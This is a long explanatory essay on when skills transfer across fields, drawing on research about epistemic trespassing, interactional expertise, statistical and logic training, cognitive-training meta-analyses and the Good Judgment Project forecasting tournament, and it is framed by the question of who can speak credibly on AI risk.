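# Which skills carry over from one field to another, and who can speak credibly on AI risk and governance

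## When a skill supports a claim in another field

Transfer means using in one setting what a person learned in another. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, often with schoolchildren, but it also matters in public debate, because people trained in one field often make claims in another. For example, physicists write about epidemics, chemists about vitamins, and forecasters about wars. This is common in debates about the risks and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), since the questions draw on computer science, security, economics and law, and hardly anyone is trained in all of them. Some people say that a general skill, such as statistics or forecasting, gives their view special weight, but whether it does depends on the skill and the claim.

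A statistician who reads that 47 per cent of the 20 patients in a medical trial recovered can tell that the figure is wrong, because nine patients would be 45 per cent and ten would be 50. This takes no knowledge of the disease, and any reader can check the arithmetic. But suppose the statistician then concludes from the trial's data that a mineral deficiency causes the disease. To judge that claim, one would want to know how doctors diagnose the disease, which patients never reach a hospital, and what happened when earlier researchers tried giving people the mineral. Training in statistics doesn't provide that knowledge.

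The statistician has a method skill, meaning skill in a procedure that many fields use. They lack subject knowledge, which is knowledge of a field's facts and data, its past mistakes and its unwritten practice. A specialist has subject knowledge of the question at hand, while a generalist relies on method skill and works on questions from many fields. A person's home field is the set of questions for which they have both the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it, and it can be much narrower than their job title suggests. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of someone who can reliably assess claims about the evolution of viruses but will typically lack the competence to judge whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. A licence is a reason for listeners to give someone's claim more weight than an intelligent layperson's, though nobody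 needs one to speak. The statistician has a licence for the correction but not for claims about the cause.

### Evidence and skills

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) defines a field by its questions. He counts someone as an expert in it only if they have both enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert need not be right. Newton was an expert in the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Ballantyne calls experts trespassers when they pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence, the skills or both. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and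 did not find the effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. An expert from one field who sees this has a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne expects "my skills transfer" to be among the most common defences. He grants that it sometimes holds, but points out that it helps little even then, because a person whose skills carry over completely still lacks the other field's evidence.

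He has two further reasons for doubt. First, an outsider has no track record in the new field, and success in another field is a poor substitute for one. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims to play bebop in the style of Oscar Peterson, the sensible response is to ask for a performance. Second, general strategies depend on knowledge of the field. "Generate alternative explanations" is sound advice, but a person who does not know the field cannot think of the alternatives. Ballantyne and the psychologist David Dunning make the same point about "critical thinking", the skill that outsiders tend to cite. Their *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* concludes that the further people go from their own field, the less likely their skills are to transfer.

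Many fields overlap, so making a claim in another field is often less suspect than it would be if fields were separate. A haematologist in charge of a patient may turn down an oncologist's advice to attempt a bone marrow transplant because the patient cannot absorb enough food to be fit for one. The haematologist claims no special knowledge of cancer, but shares a great deal of medical knowledge with the oncologist and has the patient's whole condition in view. Likewise, an estate agent who has watched many mortgages go through can spot a mistake in the mortgage papers. In cases like these, a presumption against the outsider seems wrong. It makes more sense to ask how far the two fields share the knowledge that the particular claim requires. This argument gives less support to a forecaster or a logician whose skill is supposed to work everywhere, because it relies on shared subject knowledge,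 which a pure generalist lacks.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also hold that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add a condition that few outsiders meet, which is knowing how and to whom to defer. Deferring here means taking the opinions in a field and the shape of its debates very seriously, and being careful in dissent. Levy and Varley regard this as a kind of know-how that comes from long experience in a field. General training may supply a little of it. Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey in which people who understood how scientific method limits what scientists can claim were more deferential towards scientific conclusions about vaccines, climate change and nuclear power, though a survey of this kind can't show whether the understanding produced the deference. The condition matters far more for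 the statistician's theory of the disease than for the correction, because a person can see that 47 per cent of 20 is not a whole number of patients without knowing whom to trust in medicine.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the new task resembles the old one and far when it does not. They compare the tasks by subject matter, physical setting, purpose and the time between them. Ballantyne describes an experiment, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, in which schoolboys shot an air gun at an underwater target. One group had first heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light at the water's surface that makes the target appear out of place. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had heard no explanation. This was near transfer, because the gun and the purpose were the same and little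 time had passed. An astrophysicist who takes up the philosophy of mind is attempting far transfer. Researchers are often pessimistic about the evidence for far transfer, though some experiments on training in statistics have been more encouraging.

A study by the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg, which Ballantyne also describes, comes closer to the situation of a generalist. Wineburg gave professional historians and pupils in their last year of high school a set of fragmentary and inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolution. Only some of the historians specialised in American history, but all of them judged how far to believe each document by considering what the witness could have seen and intended. The pupils interpreted the documents through their own experience. The historians did better than the pupils, and the specialists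 in American history did better than the other historians. So the historians' method helped even without knowledge of the period, and that knowledge helped further. But reading old documents about an unfamiliar war is still history, so the result doesn't show that a historian's skills would carry over to economics.

Transfer can fail in two ways. People may not see that a skill applies. In one experiment, participants who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. People may also apply a skill where it does not belong. Experimenters slipped this problem in among ordinary sums: "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship ..." About three quarters of the schoolchildren gave a number, and one boy who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in problems like this. People with a powerful method are particularly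 at risk of this second mistake, because a statistical model will produce a figure whether or not it suits the question. They will also find the mistake hard to notice because, as Ballantyne observes, drawing on work by Dunning and Justin Kruger, the knowledge a person needs to judge well in a field is much the same knowledge they need to recognise good judgment in it.

### Fluency and experience from elsewhere

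An outsider can also come to understand a field by spending years among its specialists. The sociologist Harry Collins did this with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and found that he could take part in their technical conversations. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this interactional expertise, which is an understanding of a practice gained through immersion in the talk of the people who do it, without doing it oneself. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

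The standard for interactional expertise is high. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough for the big detectors to reach their planned sensitivity through extra length alone. Collins, drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had run with "power recycling", a set-up the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the set-up could add noise of its own, though he called such noise technical and not fundamental. Collins and Evans suggest that readers who could not have thought of his question have less interactional expertise than Collins had, however clearly they feel they followed the physics.

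After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove signs of style. The result is therefore good evidence that a non-physicist can talk sensibly about the physics, but the test did not examine whether one can do it. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he has since described the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. He and Evans object to people using "interactional expertise" to claim a right to speak in technical debates when they have no independent grounds for saying they have it.

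Some physicists think this account undervalues general skills. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, argues that a physicist from another specialism would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a fluent sociologist would, because experience of doing physics and general skills in mathematics, instruments and data would count for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists care about. The reviewer offers this as a judgment, not a finding, but a test that bans mathematics cannot rule it out.

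The reviewer's idea is close to referred expertise, which is experience from one field applied to another. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, developed the concept from interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. Such directors make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the working scientists have to accept those decisions. Two interviews with successful managers are weak support for a general theory, but Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, later made the concept more precise by separating judgments about people from judgments about the science. An experienced manager knows that scientists who champion one approach often insist that rival ideas cannot work and that their own is simple and ready to use. The manager can discount such claims in a new science without understanding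 its content. But applying high-energy physics to the design of a gravitational-wave detector requires at least interactional expertise in the new field.

Collins and colleagues also describe a more modest arrangement, in which specialists bring in an outsider to solve a set of equations or analyse a dataset. The outsider doesn't need to be fluent in the field, because the specialists take responsibility for fitting the result into their own work. A statistician on a medical team has this support, but loses it when publishing alone on the cause of a disease.

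Credentials are an imperfect guide to who the specialists are. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists dealing with contaminated sheep in Cumbria, in north-west England, treated the problem as one of isotopes, soil and vegetation. According to Collins and colleagues, the scientists overlooked the sheep farmers, who had technical knowledge that the problem called for.

### Feedback, calibration and the Brier score

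Listeners still have to work out whether an outsider's judgment is any good. For intuitive judgments, the best-known answer comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and a person who has had an adequate chance to learn them. Learning them takes practice and prompt, clear feedback on whether a judgment was right.

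Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. A trader's hunch about a single stock fails the first condition, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

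People can be skilled at some tasks in their profession and weak at others. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. In an early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition, although they knew the rules for calculating them. Skill with a method may therefore not carry over to another task in the same field, let alone to a different field. Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do, but the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

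These conditions apply to intuition. An explicit calculation is a checkable output, a result that others can test without relying on the author's reputation, and it can earn belief even when its author has had no feedback in the field. Claims about the future fall in between, because others can check them only once the events have or have not happened. Two measures are common. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome,

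Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the same forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.64.

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and have different Brier scores. Say that five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster gives 0.8 to five of the events, four of which happen, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which happens. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The first needed to know only the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in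 similar past cases. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since easy questions improve everyone's score. A good score on elections due within the year is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting events decades away, and forecasts of those events may have no score at all during the time they matter.

When someone applies a skill outside their home field, there are three questions to answer. Did the method itself carry over, or a feel for how specialists behave, or only the confidence? What was missing, and did the outsider learn it, borrow it from a colleague or do without it? How could anyone check the claim, by redoing the work, waiting for the outcome or looking at the person's record on similar questions?

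## Training in statistics and logic, tested on unfamiliar problems

For centuries European schools taught Latin, arithmetic and logic partly because educators believed these subjects train the mind for everything else. Psychologists call this belief formal discipline, and the American psychologist Edward Thorndike did more than anyone to discredit it. In 1901 he and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements, which became the theory of identical elements. Thorndike found little transfer even between tasks that look alike, such as estimating the areas of rectangles of different sizes and shapes, as Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett recount in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988). He also compared high school students' test scores in autumn and spring and found that a year of Latin gave no advantage. He concluded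 that training the mind "means the development of thousands of particular independent capacities".

If Thorndike was right, a statistics course improves people's answers to the kinds of problem it covers and not much else. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, thought that Thorndike's followers had generalised from the wrong rules. A trick for estimating rectangles is of little use elsewhere, but some rules apply almost everywhere. People pick up rough versions of these rules in ordinary life, so teaching might improve them.

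### Lessons in the law of large numbers

One such rule is the law of large numbers, which says that a large random sample is likely to resemble the population more closely than a small one. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) asked people why a businesswoman is usually disappointed when she returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent. Most people without statistical training look for a cause, such as the chef quitting or the woman expecting too much. The statistical answer is that one meal is a very small sample, so the excellent first meal may just have been luck.

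Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants. Ten superb ones serve an excellent meal 90 per cent of the time, and the other 90 do so 20 per cent of the time. If the businesswoman tries each restaurant once, she can expect excellent meals at 9 of the superb ones and 18 of the others. When she goes back to those 27, she can expect (9 × 0.9) + (18 × 0.2) = 11.7 excellent meals, or 43 per cent, even though no restaurant has got worse.

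Among college students who had never taken statistics, 5 per cent gave a statistical answer of any kind. Among technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all doctoral-level scientists who had taken many statistics courses, 80 per cent did. In another version of the problem, the diner is a businessman in Japan who can't read the menu and chooses each dish by dropping a pencil on it. Half of the untrained students gave a statistical answer here. Many of them therefore had some form of the rule but didn't think to use it until the problem made chance obvious. Only 10 per cent of the untrained students' statistical answers properly explained why one visit is unreliable, compared with almost 80 per cent of the scientists'.

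This comparison can't show that the courses made the difference. The scientists were probably abler to begin with, and Fong and colleagues note that they may also have had more experience of superb restaurants. In a fairer test, the researchers randomly assigned 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey to different kinds of training or to none. Some read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70 per cent were blue. Others read three worked examples about everyday matters, and a third group did both, in a session of about 25 minutes. Everyone then answered 15 problems to which the law of large numbers applied. People with no training gave statistical answers to 42 per cent of them, compared with 56 per cent after the lesson on the rule, 54 per cent after the examples and 64 per cent after both. Another group,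 who had read only a short definition of the law, scored 44 per cent, so a reminder of the law doesn't explain the gains.

The researchers also included problems with large samples, to check whether the lesson had taught people to complain about small samples even where that would be a mistake. On four of the seven problems that could reveal this error, it was either very rare or about equally common in all groups. On the other three, about 16 per cent of trained people made it, compared with 10 per cent of untrained people. Training did make the error more common on these problems, but the increase was small compared with the gains.

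In a second experiment, 166 Michigan undergraduates each learned the rule with examples of only one kind: chance devices such as slot machines, measurable things such as sports results, or personal judgments such as which college one would like. Training raised the share of statistical answers from 53 per cent to between 72 and 81 per cent, and students did no better on the kind of problem they had studied than on the others. This is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's view, at least if his "elements" are defined by subject matter.

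But the students took the test straight after the lesson, in the same room, and the booklet told trained students that the law of large numbers might help. People rarely get such a hint in ordinary life. Fong and colleagues therefore telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half of them in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were conducting a survey of opinions on sport. They asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. (An exceptional season is partly due to luck, which seldom repeats.) The share of statistical answers rose from 16 per cent at the start of the course to 37 per cent at the end, and from 50 to 70 per cent on a similar question about batting averages. The course made no difference on two other questions, one about tie-breaks in squash and one about a study of married athletes, and the researchers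 could not say why.

The phone survey is the most convincing of these experiments, because the students did not know they were being tested and were chosen at random for the late call. But even after a full term of statistics, 63 per cent of the students still explained the rookie's decline without using statistics.

Transfer to a new topic also weakens with time. In an experiment published in 1991, Fong and Nisbett trained students on problems about either sport or ability testing. They then tested some students on the topic they had studied and others on the new one, either immediately or two weeks later. Students tested immediately did about as well on the new topic as on the old one. After two weeks, the training still helped with the new topic, but less than with the old one.

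### Two years of graduate school

People who claim authority from a method have usually trained for years, not 25 minutes, so Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan. They compared first-year students with third-year students, and later retested many of the first-years at the start of their third year. The first part of the test covered statistics and research method. In a typical question, a mayor credits the police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime, and the student has to pick the fact that would most weaken the claim. The best answer is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby, which serve as a control group. The second part had "if-then" logic problems, and the third measured verbal reasoning, in which the researchers expected students in every discipline to improve slightly.

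In the retest, the psychology students had improved at statistics and method by an amount that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 times. The medical students had also clearly improved, but the law and chemistry students had not. On the if-then problems, students in law, medicine and psychology improved and chemistry students did not, though a comparison of separate year groups showed no significant gain for any discipline. Verbal scores rose by between 4 and 14 per cent, with no significant difference between disciplines, so the psychology and medical students had not simply become better at tests in general.

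Only 18 chemists remained for the retest, so their result is weak evidence by itself. Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison of first- and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with more chemists. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, adjusted for the students' admission test scores.

| Reasoning test | Social-science psychology, year 1 → 3 | Natural-science psychology, year 1 → 3 | Chemistry, year 1 → 3 |
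|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and method | 40.5 → 64.2 | 47.4 → 36.1 | 29.0 → 33.8 |
| If-then problems | 32.7 → 51.6 | 53.3 → 36.1 | 39.3 → 31.3 |
| Verbal | 51.2 → 55.6 | 42.4 → 45.7 | 50.4 → 51.1 |

The first group includes students of personality, social, developmental and clinical psychology, and the second includes students of physiological and experimental psychology. The contrast between them is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers divided the psychologists only after noticing that gains were smaller at UCLA than at Michigan, and there were eight natural-science students in the first year and nine in the third. None of the declines in the table is statistically significant. The result for chemistry is more reliable because it was the same at two universities.

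Lehman and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to what each field teaches. Chemistry students learn no statistics in their first two years and deal mostly with causes that always produce their effects. Medical students learn how often tests give false positives. They also learn that smokers are likely to drink coffee, which makes it easy to blame the wrong habit for a disease. Psychologists run studies of people and constantly have to think about control groups. Chemistry is about as demanding as these fields, so hard study alone did not produce the gains. A doctorate in "science" is therefore poor evidence that someone can judge a messy statistical claim, unless we know that their training included such claims.

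### The card task and the logic course

Formal logic seems even more likely to carry over to every field, because its rules aren't about any particular subject. The standard test is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If a card's letter is a vowel, then its number is even"?

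The answer, which few people get right, is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The B doesn't matter, because the rule concerns only vowels. The 4 doesn't matter either, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number. In general, to test "if p, then q" one checks the cases of p and the cases of not-q.

Yet most people can apply the same logic when it is presented as a rule about permission. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a health official at Manila airport, who must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. One side of each form shows whether the passenger is entering or in transit, and the other lists the passenger's vaccinations. The official has to turn over the form marked "entering" and the form that lists no cholera vaccination, which correspond to the A and the 7.

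Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, argue that people have general sets of rules for certain kinds of situation, such as getting permission, and that these rules are tied to goals. Someone who thinks about permission knows what a violation would look like and looks for one. To test this, they removed all familiar content and gave people only the rule that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 60 per cent of people solved that version, against 20 per cent for Wason's original cards, so familiarity with airports or vaccines is not the whole explanation.

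This may be why logic lessons have done so badly. In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver found that neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor a full college course in logic improved performance on the card task. A short lesson on obligations did improve it, particularly when the problem made practical sense. According to a summary of the group's work in Grantome, a database of research grants, lessons in practical rules like these still helped a week or two later, while lessons in formal rules did not help even immediately.

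However, some evidence suggests that logic courses can help outside logic. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compared an ordinary undergraduate logic course with one that used a graphical computer program, and reported significant transfer from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. The card task is a narrow test, and a student who fails it may still have become better at following an argument in words. But the card experiments provide little evidence that formal training prevents elementary mistakes on unfamiliar material.

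### Memory games, chess and music

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the mind as one strengthens a muscle, with exercises for working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) or with chess, music and video games. The hope is that a better memory or sharper attention will then help with everything else. The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis of meta-analyses by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), which combines results from 332 samples and 21,968 participants. They measured each effect as

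g ≈ (gain of trained group − gain of control group) / standard deviation of scores before training,

with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means that the trained group gained half a standard deviation more than the control group.

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.19 after all corrections. On dissimilar tasks, such as tests of reasoning or language, the average effect of all the programmes was 0.12 before correction. Sala and colleagues then corrected for the placebo effect and publication bias. People who know they are getting brain training may try harder than people who are getting nothing, so the researchers kept only studies in which the control group also did something engaging and mentally demanding. Publication bias arises because studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished, and unusually large effects in small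 studies are a sign of it. With both corrections, the effect fell from 0.12 to 0.00.

When their tests found no clear effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero. This biases the result towards their conclusion, but it matters little here because the average effect in studies with active control groups was only 0.04 even before correcting for publication bias. The evidence on chess is much more limited than the rest, with only three samples that had an active control group.

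Some researchers remain more hopeful. A paper by 48 of them starts from the assumption that each kind of training has its own pattern of effects. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala reply that small studies will produce different results by chance alone, and that after allowing for chance they find no remaining differences between the programmes.

### Teaching a rule and exercising a capacity

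These results don't necessarily contradict the Michigan experiments. Sala and colleagues advise schools and professions to concentrate on subject knowledge instead of "general and allegedly transferable skills", but none of the programmes they analysed taught anything like the law of large numbers. A memory exercise is meant to enlarge a capacity, whereas a statistics lesson gives people a rule that they can apply to a new problem, and perhaps only rules transfer.

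Graduate training in psychology and medicine, which teach the relevant rules, helped students with statistical problems, but two years of chemistry did not. This is rough evidence that training carries over through the rules it teaches rather than by strengthening a general capacity for thinking. The logic course fits this explanation less well, because students learned rules there and still failed to use them on the card problems. To use a rule, people apparently also need either a rough version of it that they already have, as with permissions and samples, or enough practice to notice when it applies.

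A large part of the difficulty seems to be noticing that the solution to one problem could help with another. In the experiment with the medical and military puzzles, nearly everyone succeeded once the experimenters mentioned that one story might help with the other, according to American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020). Comparing cases can help people notice this without a hint. In another experiment, business students compared two stories in which the same type of contract solved the problem, one about a shipping dispute between companies and one about two students planning a holiday. Two weeks later, they were more likely to use that type of contract in a new case than students who had only read the stories.

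A person may see that a rule applies but lack the knowledge to apply it. For example, people who have studied research methods know that a control group should resemble the treated group in all relevant ways, but in a study of learning, deciding which ways are relevant takes knowledge of earlier research on learning and memory. Ballantyne places the same limit on general strategies, and practice with samples does not remove it.

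Comparing the two bodies of research is not quite fair, however. Sala and colleagues corrected for publication bias across hundreds of samples, while the Michigan results come from a handful of experiments by one group of collaborators, and nobody has corrected them in the same way. The outcomes also differ, since Fong and colleagues graded whether people gave statistical explanations, which is close to what they had taught. One could even say that the results fit Thorndike's theory, with the law of large numbers as the element that problems about a gumball urn and a restaurant have in common. But the experiments do refute the stronger claim that what people learn in one subject stays in that subject.

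In a 2019 field study, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether training improves decisions when nobody reminds people of it. They gave 290 graduate students on three professional programmes a single session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. The timetable determined whether they had the training before or after the case. Those who had it first were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. The timetable did not strictly randomise the order, and one classroom case is quite different from a real launch decision. Still, the students had to recognise the problem for themselves, as an expert in an unfamiliar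 field would.

### Philosophy degrees and self-selection

Studies of whole degrees are harder to interpret because students choose their subjects. Abler pupils, for example, are more likely to take Latin, and schools with higher standards are more likely to offer it. Lehman and colleagues mention a 1982 newspaper article that recommended Latin and Greek because pupils who took them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Those differences between pupils and between schools could explain the higher scores.

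Philosophy has the same problem. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, a review by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, reported that philosophers do better than other people at logical reasoning and are more reflective and open-minded on average, but it found no good evidence that studying philosophy was the reason. A later paper, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025), reported that students who choose philosophy start out with stronger verbal abilities and more curiosity. Even after allowing for such differences, philosophy majors did better than all other majors on tests of verbal and logical reasoning. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) describe the research as covering more than 600,000 college graduates.

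The adjustment compares students who had similar SAT scores before college. Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* quotes results showing that philosophy majors did better than other students with the same SAT scores on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and on the LSAT, the test for law school. The two groups showed no significant difference on the quantitative part of the GRE. This fits the Michigan findings, since philosophy students spend years analyzing arguments and usually do little mathematics.

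Philosophy majors also scored higher on a measure of intellectual habits, but that evidence is weaker because the students rated themselves (Daily Nous, 2025). A philosophy course may teach students to value open-mindedness, and they may then describe themselves as open-minded.

Adjusting for SAT scores doesn't fully remove self-selection either. If two students have the same score, the one who enjoys arguing about abstract questions is more likely to choose philosophy, and might have improved more at verbal reasoning in any subject. Many graduates also never take the GRE or the LSAT, and those who do may not be typical of their major. Fong and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their phone survey by calling students from the same course at different times, which no one can do with a whole degree. Still, given the SAT adjustment and the large sample, philosophy probably improves verbal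 reasoning somewhat. But a better LSAT score doesn't establish sound judgment in an unfamiliar field, and American Educator cites research in which even professional philosophers changed their answers with the order and wording of the questions.

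## Volunteer forecasters against intelligence analysts

Fong and colleagues taught the law of large numbers in 25 minutes, then tested people on everyday problems. Between 2011 and 2015, another group of psychologists tried a slightly longer lesson on a much harder subject, the near future of world politics. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based teams compete to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists questions on oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* traces the tournament partly to a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people often struggled to beat simple statistical models even in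 their own areas of expertise.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The volunteers were well educated, but the project had not selected them for their knowledge of a particular country. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, which took 102 days on average. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second.

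### Training, teams and selection

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments the project ran inside the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or none. The most effective training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for base rates, average the estimates of models, polls and experts, extend trends over time, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. In the case of Berlusconi, a trained forecaster might first ask how often prime ministers in similar trouble lose office within a few months, before turning to the news from Rome.

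After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each experimental group, 60 in all or about the top 2 per cent. They called these people superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for the event happening and for it not happening, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and, on yes-or-no questions, are twice what the formula given earlier would produce.

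| Forecasters, second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8 per cent, working in a team by 18 per cent, and the two together by 28 per cent. The superforecasters scored 51 per cent lower than untrained people working alone.

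Training had the smallest effect, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. But some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before, which probably narrowed the gap. It is still remarkable that a 45-minute lesson helped for months, and Kokotajlo reports that training improved accuracy in all four years. When forecasters noted which of the lesson's principles they had used, only comparing the event with similar past cases was significantly associated with success.

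The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the best performers instead of assigning people at random, and put them all in elite teams. Nobody can tell how well the same people would have done alone or in ordinary teams. But the lead was not mainly luck. Lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the following year, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters avoided this two years in a row. About 70 per cent of them kept their status from one year to the next.

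So some skill did carry over from one political question to another. People who were accurate on some questions also tended to be accurate on others, even though nobody can be a specialist in both Zimbabwe's leadership and the oil price. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events, found that political knowledge also predicted accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Participants could choose their questions, as long as they answered at least 25 a year, so they could skip topics they knew nothing about. They had weeks to read up on the rest, and teammates to tell them what they had missed. They also saw their scores on leader boards, which is the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skill requires.

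### The 30 per cent claim

The best-known claim about the project is that superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to secret information by 30 per cent. It goes back at least to November 2013, when the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts". The main published evidence is a later study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that fewer than a fifth of that study's questions had closed when the column appeared. They say they do not know what data Ignatius saw. Both work for Good Judgment, a company that continues the project's approach.

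Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The market used play-money points and had several hundred regular participants, according to Stastny and Lehner (2018) in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market.

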